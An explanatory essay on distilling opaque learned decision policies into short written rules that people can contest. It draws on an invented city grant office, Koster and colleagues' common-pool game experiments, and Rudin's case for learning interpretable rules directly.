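# Distilling learned AI decision policies into rules that affected people can contest

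## From a learned policy to a written rule

A decision policy is a function that takes the facts of a case and returns a decision, such as approval, refusal or an amount of money. Banks, employers and public offices traditionally wrote their policies as guidelines for staff. Many now obtain them through machine learning, in which a program uses data to adjust a mathematical model until the model's outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes the resulting policy and usually nobody can read it, so a person who is refused has little to argue against. One response is distillation, which means building a simpler policy, ideally a rule that fits on a page, from the behaviour of the complicated one. How much such a rule helps depends on what the organisation does with it and what the person wants to dispute.

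### Where learned policies come from

In an invented example, a city office pays hardship grants to households in financial trouble. This year, a neural network (a model that chains together many simple arithmetic steps) has decided all 10,000 applications with no official involved. It rejected the application from Marta, who is three months behind with her rent.

The office may have trained its network on past decisions. It would have collected old applications and the caseworkers' decisions on them, and a training program would have adjusted the numbers inside the network little by little until its outputs matched those decisions in most cases. This is supervised learning, which the Royal Society's briefing *Explainable AI* (2019) describes as learning from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. A network that learns this way also copies the caseworkers' faults. Guidotti,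 Monreale and colleagues (2018) warn in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that a model trained on records of human decisions may inherit the prejudices in them.

Reinforcement learning needs no past decisions to copy. The program tries out decisions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards decisions that bring more reward over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines this formally. The situation at each moment is a state *s*, and the policy π maps it to an action, π(*s*) = *a*, or to a probability for each possible action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The office might reward its network for every household that still has its home six months later, minus the cost of the grants. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) did something similar with real people in *Using deep reinforcement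 learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, training a policy that allocates a shared resource among human players.

Either way, the product is a network. It multiplies the inputs (income, savings, rent owed and so on) by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this layer after layer. Even a modest network can hold thousands of weights. No single weight stands for a condition like "savings above 2,000 euros", since each one contributes a little to the treatment of nearly every case. Marta would therefore learn nothing useful if the office printed them all. Researchers, including those at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, have techniques for describing a model's internal activity in plain language. But a description of one computation is not yet a rule that determines the outcome of the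 next case.

Such a policy is usually called a black box. The Royal Society uses the term for models too complicated for even expert users to follow, and notes that other writers also use it for proprietary models whose owners deny access. An owner can end the secrecy by publishing the model, but publishing a network doesn't make it readable.

### Distillation

In distillation, the complex policy is called the teacher and the simpler one the student. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes training the teacher on data in the usual way, then running it on a large number of randomly sampled cases and training the student on the resulting pairs of case and output. The student therefore learns to reproduce the teacher's decisions, including any that are wrong.

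In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) used a trained network as an "oracle" to label any case they gave it, including made-up ones, and grew a decision tree from the answers. Current work on reinforcement learning takes much the same approach. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a neural network generates many state-action pairs, a tree learns from them, and the researchers then prune the tree to make it easier to read. The choice of training method affects how much of the network's policy is lost in the conversion.

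A decision tree is a rule in the form of yes-or-no questions, each path through which ends in a decision (a "leaf"). It is the most common form for this purpose: of the 34 works in Saulières's survey that build a simple stand-in for an opaque policy, 17 use a tree. Suppose the office distils its network and gets this one:

1. Is household income above 1,800 euros a month? Yes: refuse. No: go to 2.
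2. Are savings above 2,000 euros? Yes: refuse. No: go to 3.
3. Is the rent at least two months overdue? Yes: grant. No: go to 4.
4. Does a child live in the household? Yes: grant. No: refuse.

Marta's file shows an income of 1,450 euros and savings of 2,600, so she gets past line 1 and stops at line 2. Guidotti and colleagues explain that any path from the top of a tree to a leaf converts into an if-then rule. Marta's path becomes "if income is at most 1,800 and savings are above 2,000, then refuse." Her overdue rent doesn't affect the decision because she never reaches line 3.

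The checks missing from a decision path can be as informative as the checks in it. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distilled the policies of simulated rescue workers into decision trees and extracted the paths behind single actions. One worker's path checked for unexplored rooms but not for rubble, so the researchers inferred that the worker was exploring and ignoring the rubble in plain view.

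Nothing so far guarantees that the tree and the network agree. The standard measure of agreement is fidelity, the fraction of cases *x* on which the two give the same decision:

fidelity = (number of cases *x* with rule(*x*) = teacher(*x*)) ÷ (number of all cases *x*)

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines fidelity for yes-or-no decisions as the share of cases in which the tree and the network agree. It also defines a version that weights cases by how likely they are to occur. If the office runs its tree on this year's 10,000 applications and the tree matches the network's decision on 9,400 of them, fidelity is 0.94. Because this is an average, it alone doesn't show whether the tree matches the network's decision in Marta's case.

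Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of cases in which a policy gives the correct answer. Craven and Shavlik measured both on a set of 303 heart-disease records. Their tree agreed with the network in 94.1% of test cases and was correct in 81.8%, while the network was correct in 84.5%.

### Replacing the network or describing it

Once the office has its tree, it can switch the network off and use the tree to make decisions, which makes the tree a replacement rule. Or it can keep using the network to make decisions and hand out the tree as a description of what the network does, which makes the tree a surrogate rule. Marta's position would differ between the two even if the printed page were identical, because only a replacement rule is used to decide her case.

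Under a replacement rule, which decides cases in place of the network, Marta's savings are the reason she was refused, and she can confirm this by working through the rule by hand. Under a surrogate rule, which only approximates the network's decisions, her savings are a conjecture about the reason, because the network may have responded to something else in her file that tends to go with savings in other people's. If Marta proves that her savings were below the limit all along, a replacement rule commits the office to paying her, while a surrogate rule commits it, at most, to running the network again on the corrected file, which could still result in a refusal.

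If the tree replaces the network, it also changes the decision in the 600 cases where the two disagree, some for the better and some for the worse. If the network keeps making the decisions, those 600 people receive a description that contradicts the decision they got.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that researchers often blur these two projects and that there is no sensible compromise between them. The argument builds on a 2004 critique by the computer scientist Zhou and starts from a case that the network gets wrong, such as refusing a family that plainly qualified. A decision tree can gain fidelity by also refusing the family or accuracy by paying it, but not both. Anyone building a replacement should therefore pursue accuracy, whether or not the rule resembles the network. Anyone building a description should pursue fidelity,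 and should worry if the tree does better than the network, since it may hide the network's mistakes. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) also distinguishes rules for understanding a model from rules for making predictions. In reinforcement learning, individual actions have no correct answer to check against, so Bewley uses expected total reward instead of accuracy.

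### Contesting and recourse

Someone who has been refused may want a rule that helps them seek recourse or contest the decision. Seeking recourse means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different one next time. Contesting means arguing that the decision was wrong and that the office should reverse it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as directed at a future decision and contesting as directed at a past one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes them by their starting assumptions, since recourse takes the decision to be valid and contesting presumes that it may not be.

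The same explanation can help a person apply again successfully or contest the decision. Suppose the office writes to Marta that she would have received the grant with savings of 2,000 euros or less. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in a person's data for the decision to change. Marta could take it as advice, spend 600 euros and apply again. But if her account held only 1,500 euros on the day she applied, she can tell from the letter that the office has the wrong figure and send in a bank statement.

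Often, though, the facts that help a person seek recourse differ from those that help them contest a decision. Huang and Grote point out that recourse depends on features a person can change, while the features most worth contesting tend to be hard to change, such as race or age. They also describe the relationship between the person and the decision-maker as cooperative in recourse and adversarial in contesting. An office choosing the most helpful advice for Marta's next application has no particular reason to include the fact that would embarrass it.

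Understanding a decision is also not enough to contest it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) separates why an organisation made a decision from whether the decision was correct. In Stewart's example, a loan applicant learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high. To contest the decision, she would need to verify the data, test whether changing it alters the outcome, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Huang and Grote distinguish enough evidence to start a review from enough evidence to overturn the decision, and they require only the first, lower standard for a decision to count as contestable. Marta's bank statement might well meet both standards.

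### What an applicant can dispute

There are four places where Marta's refusal could have gone wrong:

- The facts used. Her savings figure may be out of date, or a clerk may have mistyped it. Huang and Grote discuss a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because of a debt-to-income ratio that could rest on exactly this sort of error. Their remedy is simply to have people confirm the data on file. What a rule adds is knowledge of which entries matter, and on the tree above Marta should start with her savings.

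- The application of the rule to the facts. The records may be right and the office may still have slipped, for instance by counting a child's savings account that its own guidance excludes. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, see this as the heart of contesting: did the decision maker follow the relevant rules in this particular case? They cite the German competition authority's inquiry into Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a rival airline went bankrupt. Lufthansa cleared itself by showing that the cheaper booking classes had filled up and that prices within each class were comparable to those of earlier years.

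- The rule itself. Perhaps 2,000 euros is too low a limit, or savings should not count against someone who faces eviction. Many systems estimate a probability *p* and decide "yes" when *p* is above a threshold τ; Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of τ as an ethical one, because it sets how much risk of error the decision maker accepts. A rule may also rely on something it shouldn't. Guidotti and colleagues recall a program that screened applicants to a London medical school in the 1970s and 1980s. It had no data on ethnicity, yet it marked down women and ethnic minorities on the strength of surnames and places of birth. And a rule can be sound in general but wrong for one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue, on the reasonable ground that vegan diets tend to be low in iron, when he has a blood disorder that gives him too much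 of it.

- The authority to decide this way. Marta may object that no network should decide hardship grants, or that the city council never approved this one. Her own file is then beside the point. Huang and Grote put such objections under a separate heading, justification, and reserve "contestability" for individual decisions. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of how American public defenders scrutinise AI in court, reports a wider usage that includes challenges to a system as a whole. The wider usage seems the better fit for a public office, since a procedure without legal authority would give everyone it refused a ground for complaint.

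### Four views

People who agree that Marta should be able to contest her refusal still disagree about what the office should do:

- Distil the network into a short rule, let the rule make the decisions, and retire the network.
- Learn a short rule directly from the data, with no network to distil.
- Keep the network in charge and give applicants a distilled rule that describes it.
- Give applicants evidence of some other kind than a rule, such as the data held on them or the chance to test the system with altered inputs.

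## The view that a distilled rule should replace the network

One view is that the city office should use its network only to search for a good policy, and then let a written rule decide the applications. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, hope that machine learning used in this way will inform policymakers without replacing them. They tested the approach with people in a game where first a network and then a written rule shared out a common resource.

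### Searching with a network, deciding with a rule

If a rule is going to make the decisions anyway, training a network first may look like a detour. The case for it is that people who design policies by hand can only test the ones they think of. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, make this argument about auctions, taxes and the sharing of public funds. A traditional modeller has to fix the form of the policy in advance, whereas a neural network can search an almost unlimited range of policies. They concede that this often costs interpretability and transparency. Replacement would keep the benefit of the search and avoid most of that cost, since the opaque model never decides a real case. (Whether someone could have found an equally good rule in the data, with no network at all, is a separate dispute.)

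One of their examples, the AI Economist, falls short of full replacement. It is a network that sets income-tax brackets in a simulated economy to achieve a high value of output multiplied by equality. A taxpayer there could check a tax bill against the brackets, but the network would still choose the brackets, and nobody could look up why the top rate rose this year. Under a full replacement, people would write down how the brackets depend on the state of the economy and then stop using the network.

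The case for deciding by rule is much older than machine learning. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) collects the standard legal arguments. Under rules, people know in advance what will follow from their actions, so they can plan. If the office had published its tree in January, Marta would have known before she applied that savings above 2,000 euros lead to a refusal. Rules also require officials to treat similar cases alike and stop them from favouring applicants they find appealing. They save the work of settling the same question again and again.

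A network can be consistent too, which complicates the argument about similar cases. The one that Koster and colleagues trained is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. But people cannot tell from outside which differences between two files affect the decision. Suppose Marta's neighbour has the same income and arrears as she does and received a grant. Using the tree, Marta can see that either the neighbour's savings are lower or the office has made a mistake. She can't tell from the network's two decisions alone whether the cases were alike.

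Citron also wants automated systems to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. This is easy for a decision tree, since the office only has to save the path each case took and the figures it used.

Citron also complains that automation moves policymaking out of public view. Programmers routinely alter rules when they turn them into code, and citizens can neither see nor debate the altered versions. Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, which was arguably a new rule that programmers had made. A trained network is worse in this respect because there is no text to compare it with. Distillation produces a text, the decision tree, which the office can publish. The city council can then hear objections to the 2,000-euro limit, and somebody has to defend that limit before anyone loses a grant because of it.

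An agency must also be able to defend a distilled rule, and readability alone doesn't ensure that. *The Automated Administrative State* criticises legal scholars for asking mainly how automation can respect due process and neglecting structural questions about agencies that automate. Legislatures give agencies power partly because agencies have expertise. An agency that copies a savings limit from its network and can't explain why 2,000 euros is better than 3,000 is contributing little of that expertise.

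### A game about a shared pool

In the game that Koster and colleagues designed, four players depend on a pool of at most 200 units, which the players know as flowers in a field. Each round, a "manager" divides flowers among the players, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. Kept flowers become money for that player. Returned flowers grow by 40% and go back into the pool:

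new pool = min(200, old pool − flowers offered + 1.4 × flowers returned)

The game lasts 40 rounds, a number the players don't know, unless the pool runs out first. In any single round, a player earns most by keeping everything. But if the manager pays out the whole pool and the players together keep more than about 29% of it, the pool shrinks. A player screen reproduced in the study's preprint by Koster and colleagues shows a round in which four players receive 50 flowers each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The pool drops from 200 to 58.8 (1.4 × 42) in that round.

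Two simple ways of sharing fail. If the manager gives each player a quarter of the flowers, players can rely on what others return without returning any themselves, and the pool usually collapses. If the manager instead divides the flowers in proportion to what each player last returned, anyone who returns nothing receives nothing, so they have nothing to return and can never rejoin.

To find a better manager, the researchers recorded 537 games among people and trained neural networks to imitate the players, so that they could simulate far more games than they could have run with people. They then used reinforcement learning to train a network as manager, with the total number of kept flowers (the surplus) as its reward. Its inputs were the previous round's offers and contributions and the current size of the pool, and it had a memory of earlier rounds.

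In the first experiment, 160 groups of four people played under one of four managers, with 40 groups per manager. The managers were equal sharing, proportional sharing, a half-and-half mixture of the two, and the trained network. Groups under the network earned a surplus about 150% greater than groups under proportional sharing, the best of the other three. They were also less unequal, with a Gini coefficient just above 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional sharing. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Equal and mixed sharing scored about 0.1, but largely because everyone ended up poor. No game under proportional sharing reached round 40 with all four players still receiving flowers. Under the network, 65% of games lasted to the end, and in 55% of those all four players were still receiving flowers.

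### From the network's habits to a formula

Koster and colleagues found that the network shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured the contributors when it was low. To check that the size of the pool caused this, they fed the network false pool sizes in simulated games. When they understated the pool by 90%, the network behaved much like the proportional manager, and when they overstated it, the offers became more equal.

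Its treatment of players who returned little was also distinctive. It typically cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer, apparently to draw them back in. More generally, its offers were a better guide to what players would return in the same round than past contributions were to its offers. Even after all this, Koster and colleagues judged the network's policy hard to understand or explain. So they kept one of the patterns, that equality rises with the pool, and built a formula around it:

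offer = *w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · *s*, with *w* = (*R*/200)²²

Here *R* is the size of the pool and *s* is the player's share of everything the group returned in the last round. The first term divides flowers equally and the second divides them by contribution. The weight *w* sets the balance between the two terms. It is 1 when the pool is full and falls steeply as the pool shrinks.

The researchers chose the exponent 22 by trying about a hundred exponents on the virtual players and keeping the one with the highest surplus. They also worked out why a high exponent does well. If the manager starts sharing equally while the pool is still small, a player who would otherwise return flowers receives less than one and can't return anything, because the game accepts only whole flowers.

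Suppose the four players' last contributions were in the ratio 30 : 20 : 10 : 0. With 190 flowers in the pool, *w* is 0.95²², or about 0.32. Each player then gets an equal share of *w* × 47.5, or about 15.4 flowers, and the other 128.5 are divided in proportion to contributions. With 150 flowers, *w* is only about 0.002.

| Player's share of the last contributions | Offer when the pool holds 190 | Offer when the pool holds 150 |
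|---|---|---|
| One half | 79.6 | 74.9 |
| One third | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| One sixth | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| Nothing | 15.4 | 0.07 |

Anyone with a calculator can work out more of the rule's consequences. A player who returned nothing gets a whole flower only once the pool reaches about 169, so the rule shuts such players out until then. Because the rule distributes the whole pool every round, a low pool consists of exactly 1.4 times what the players just returned, and each player's offer is roughly 1.4 times their own last contribution. When the pool is low, the rule therefore works like a private savings account that earns 40% interest a round, and sharing begins only when the pool is nearly full.

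Replacing the network with a rule is meant to let players contest decisions in this way. A player who receives 0.07 flowers can ask whether the pool stood at 150, whether the record of contributions is right, and whether the manager did the sum correctly. The player can also accept all of that and argue that the threshold of 169 is too high. If the network had made the offer, the player could at best point out that it was very small.

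### The rule against the network

In the second experiment, 40 groups each played under proportional sharing, the written rule and the network. The rule and the network both produced a larger surplus and kept more players in the game than proportional sharing did, and their surpluses did not differ significantly. Groups were more equal under the rule than under either alternative. The researchers therefore detected no loss from replacing the network with a one-line formula.

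For the third experiment, the researchers retrained the network with new virtual players, fitted to 990 games that now included people's responses to good managers. They ran 80 groups under each mechanism to detect smaller differences. Groups earned more under the network than under the rule (*z* = 2.35, p < 0.05), but the rule again gave the more equal result, by a much clearer margin (*z* = 5.64).

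Replacing the network with a rule therefore loses some performance when the network is retrained on new data and the rule is not updated. The researchers did not distill a new rule from the retrained network, so it is unknown whether doing so would have closed the gap. An office that adopted this approach would presumably want to repeat the search every few years and submit each new version of the rule to the council. It would also want to know how well the rule works as people get used to it. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row, and the surplus under the retrained network grew from the first game to the third, but the experiment compared the network with proportional sharing and did not test the written rule.

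It is easy to read too much into the greater equality, because the network was rewarded only for total surplus, regardless of how the players divided it. When Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality in simulations, the network's results also became more equal, but the surplus shrank. Someone has to choose the balance between equality and surplus whether a network or a formula makes the offers, but a formula makes that choice easier to see.

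### A good policy and a poor portrait

Nobody measured how faithfully the rule describes the network, and the researchers had tuned it for surplus, not for agreement with the network. The differences in inequality suggest that the two treat people differently. A more telling difference appears in the preprint, where Koster and colleagues report that the network sometimes shut out players who had just returned a sizeable amount. The rule can't do that, because its second term always gives players something for what they contribute. If the network had stayed in charge and the players had received the formula as an account of its behaviour, the account would have been wrong for the players with the best reason to complain.

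As Bewley argued, a loose fit is no defect in a rule meant to replace the network, but it does affect how much credit the network deserves. The network's contribution was the idea that equality should rise with the pool. People chose the formula and used the virtual players to set the exponent. The virtual players also predicted how real groups would fare under the rule, although their training data contained no games played under it. A researcher who had thought of the same idea unaided could have done the rest without training a network as manager. But nobody on the team seems to have thought of it until they saw the network do it, and the search is meant to find such ideas.

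Restricting the network before training can also narrow the gap between network and rule. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, a 2022 study led by Koster, did this with a related game in which a network learned to win players' votes. The researchers gave the network no memory, so that its whole policy fitted on a two-dimensional chart and they could put it into words. Roughly, it paid people according to the fraction of their own starting money that they contributed, and paid almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. A written rule leaves out less of a policy this simple. In one experiment, 62.4% of players preferred the policy to human referees who had trained for the task. The researchers present their method as a way of designing policies, not as an argument for "AI government", and say that elected people should remain responsible for putting policies into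 effect.

### What the players knew

The strongest result in favour of replacing the network is that players preferred the rule. In questionnaires after the second and third experiments, they rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the network, and were keener to play under it again. This held in the third experiment even though the network earned more.

However, the two sets of players had read different descriptions of the manager. Players under the rule learned that the manager would give to everyone when flowers were plentiful and favour the biggest contributors when they were scarce. Players under the network learned only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. According to the Methods section, Koster and colleagues made this second message less informative on purpose. Unsurprisingly, players found the mechanism with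 the better explanation easier to understand, and the explanation may also have raised its fairness ratings. The difference may even have affected the surplus, since *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* warns that behaviour may depend on how researchers choose to describe a mechanism. No groups played under the rule with the vague message, or under the network with a description of how it usually behaved, so the results don't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its explanation.

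A supporter of replacement could answer that the experiment's lopsided comparison between an explained rule and an unexplained network is realistic, because an office can explain a rule but can't explain a network. That seems right, and the experiment suggests that people prefer the explained rule when those are the options. But it is much weaker evidence that they prefer this particular way of sharing.

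These results are also limited as evidence about contesting. The players under the rule read only a paraphrase of the formula, and nobody could have worked out from "a lot of flowers" that re-entry begins at about 169. Citron worried about programmers distorting a rule when they translate it into code, and translating code into plain language can lose just as much. Marta can check her refusal only if the text she receives includes the actual limits. The game also had no way to appeal. The ratings show that people approved of the rule, but not that they could have used it to catch a mistake.

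### Fitting a rule to the network's own choices

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) is a more recent study that comes closer to distillation in the strict sense. It simulates 50 players, each linked to some of the others. Each player is at the centre of a local pool shared with their direct neighbours, so most players belong to several pools at once. A trained neural network, the allocator, divides up every pool. No humans took part, and the simulated players follow a fixed formula that makes them likely to copy neighbours who are doing better.

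The researchers assumed that the allocator was blending three principles: equal shares, shares by contribution, and a payment to the player at the centre. For thousands of situations, they found the blend closest to the allocator's own division. They then averaged the blends over similar situations to produce a table of weights.

The allocator divides each pool into shares, so exact agreement is the wrong measure. Oin and colleagues instead used the average gap between the share that the table gives a person and the share that the allocator gives. Their simpler table, M1, uses only the average wealth of the people around a pool. When everyone has four neighbours, a pool has five members and the average share is 0.2. In this setting, M1's average gap over 40,000 situations was 0.0068, which is small by comparison. In the poorest groups, though, the gap was 0.070, about a third of an average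 share. People in those groups, who have the least to fall back on, could be badly misled if they relied on M1 as a description of the allocator.

The second table, M2, also accounts for how many connections the central player has. It has 46 rows of three weights each. Its average gap was 0.0126 on a harder web, in which a few players have many connections and most have few.

M2 did better than the allocator it came from when used in its place. The researchers ran both on new webs of four types for 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of a training game. M2 kept cooperation high and inequality fairly low on all four. The allocator became unstable on two of them, with falling cooperation and rising inequality. M1 did well only where everyone had the same number of neighbours. M2's results count against the assumption that a simpler rule must perform worse than the policy it was distilled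 from. M2 may have done better because averaging over many situations removed quirks that the allocator had picked up from its training webs.

The allocator had help, which complicates the account in which a network discovers a policy and people write it down. Early in training, the researchers had it imitate three hand-written policies, including a version of the rule from Koster and colleagues' game. Seven of eight training runs reached a high level of cooperation with all three policies, but none did when the Koster rule was left out. An earlier distilled rule therefore helped to train a new network, which the researchers then distilled. The new rule's blend of equal and proportional shares may have come from the earlier one, although the imitation stopped halfway through training and M2's use of connections was new.

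The two studies also arrived at different advice. In Koster and colleagues' game, the manager should share equally when the pool is nearly full. In M1, the weight on equal shares is highest, at about 40%, in the poorest groups, where it keeps people from dropping out. The games differ enough for both to be right, since one rule depends on the common pool and the other on what people own. But a city that used the first study's rule, "share equally in good times," for hardship grants might do the opposite of what its situation required.

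### From games to grants

Koster and colleagues caution that success in a stylised game doesn't guarantee that similar principles would work in more complex settings. Their participants also all came from the UK and the USA. The game suits short rules unusually well because four contributions and a pool size describe the situation almost completely, whereas a household's circumstances may include things that no line of a decision tree covers.

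Engineers already distil networks into rules meant to run in their place. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system for controlling mobile phone networks that compiles a trained policy into a table of if-then lines. For each possible action, it keeps the rule with the greatest weight and discards rules whose weight is too small. The table itself runs on the controller, and operators can audit it line by line. A separate component, the "shield", then applies the operator's limits and the technical standards and produces the final action. Anyone who audited only the table would miss that step. If Marta's office put a similar check after its tree, such as a cap on the month's total spending, it would have to publish the check along with the tree.

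The office would also find it harder to test its rule than the researchers did. They could give the rule to 40 groups of people and count the flowers. Running the tree over old applications would only measure the tree's fidelity to the network. A replacement should be judged by whether its decisions lead to better or worse results, such as whether families keep their homes. For the 600 households on which the tree and the network disagree, the office has seen the results of the network's decisions and can only guess what the tree's would have led to. To find out, it would have to let the tree decide some real applications while the network decided the rest.

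## The view that the rule should be learned directly

The city office could also skip the network and search its records for a good short rule from the start. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For decisions that can seriously harm someone, Rudin wants organisations to use models that people can read, instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. The argument is mainly about tabular data, where each person has a row and each column, such as income, savings or months of unpaid rent, makes sense by itself.

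For such data, Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models helped more, because it revealed problems in the data that the team could then correct.

### Three rules against 130 facts

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, and found this list, which is about as accurate:

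1. Aged 18 to 20 and male? Predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences? Predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, more than three prior offences? Predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The comparison is limited evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is more relevant. The company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models predicted defaults just as well.

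CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Older programs build a rule one condition at a time and never reconsider the early choices. Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough.

A short rule also makes clerical mistakes less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries, which a defendant can check in a minute.

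Rudin proposes a law that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would ban deploying a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only make organisations report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Under the stronger law, the office would have to show that it had looked for an equally good rule and failed to find one, and Marta wouldn't need to prove the network wrong.

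### Why a simple model is likely to exist

The theory behind this view starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of good models as

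{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + θ }

Here *F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L* is a model's error on the training data, and θ is a small allowance, such as one percentage point. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model. To prove this, Semenova and colleagues have to assume that some simple model closely approximates each good complicated one.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the set of good models is often large. Outcomes depend partly on chance. Of two households with identical files, one may keep its home because an uncle lends it money. Complicated models tend to fit such accidents and then do badly on new cases, so analysts move to simpler models. A larger fraction of these simpler models are nearly as good as the best one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) works out these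 steps and proves, for one type of regression, that adding noise to the data increases the share of good models.

An office can roughly estimate beforehand whether the search will succeed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms. If they all score about the same, the set of good models is probably large. One of those algorithms could well be a neural network, and Rudin accepts black boxes as a benchmark, so the office may train a network as long as it doesn't use the network to make decisions.

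This argument does not hold in several cases. The first is when chance has little effect on the outcomes in the data. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair, and Rudin agrees that huge neural networks dominate work on images and language. If the office's network read applicants' letters as well as their figures, the theory would give no reason to expect that a one-page rule could replace it.

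"Simpler" in the theory may also mean only a smoother curve, whereas Marta needs a rule short enough to work through by hand. Even if a short rule exists, finding the best one can take an enormous amount of computing. And some researchers doubt that one usually exists. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that many interesting real-world problems are beyond readable models. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can follow it.

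The argument also applies to predicting what happens to people, but not to imitating a network, because a network usually produces the same output for the same file. A short tree may therefore match a network's accuracy and still have low fidelity to it.

### Rules made by rounding

Some short rules take very little computing to find. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called select-regress-and-round. An analyst selects a few features, fits a standard regression that gives each one a weight, then rescales the weights and rounds them to whole numbers.

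They tried it on 165,000 cases in which a judge had to release a defendant before trial or set bail. For this rule they picked the two features themselves, age and the number of earlier failures to appear in court:

| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
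| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 24-year-old with one earlier failure to appear has 12 points and must post bail. If the recorded failure to appear belongs to someone else with the same name, the correct total is 6, and the defendant can prove it without knowing any statistics.

The judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that their rule would release 84%, and that 13.6% of all defendants would miss a court date. A random forest, which combined the predictions of 1,000 decision trees and used 64 features, did almost exactly as well as the rule.

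They then tested the method on 22 public datasets, and here the simple rules did perform worse. Rules with at most five features ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 87% of the time on average, against 92% for random forests that used every feature. Jung and colleagues consider this gap smaller than one might have expected. That's fair, but the gap also means that "myth" is too strong a word for the trade-off in general.

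The bail figures are estimates because nobody knows whether a defendant required to post bail would have come to court if released without it. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes with a statistical model. Judges may also have noticed things that the records omit, such as a defendant's manner. To check how much this could matter, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that doubled the odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. Their estimates typically changed by about half a percentage point.

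### Choosing a tree by its estimated benefit

The bail rule ranks people by risk, but a grants office needs to know how much difference a grant would make. A household that will lose its home with or without the grant may be at the highest risk and gain nothing. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (Zhou, Athey and Wager, 2018) describes how to find the tree whose decisions would have done the most good. It extends earlier work by Athey and Wager, which covered only choices between two decisions.

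For each past application, the office would need the facts *X*, the decision *A* and the outcome *Y*. *Y* is 1 if the household still had its home six months later and 0 if not.

1. Split the applications into, say, five parts. For each part, use the other four to fit two models. The outcome model μₐ(*x*) estimates how a household with facts *x* would fare under decision *a*. The propensity model eₐ(*x*) estimates how likely caseworkers were to make decision *a* for such a household.
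2. Give every application a score for each possible decision, including the one that the caseworker didn't make. For a decision not made, the score is simply μₐ(*X*). For the decision made, it is μₐ(*X*) + (*Y* − μₐ(*X*)) / eₐ(*X*).
3. Add up the scores of the decisions that a candidate tree would make. Search all trees of a given depth and keep the one with the highest total.

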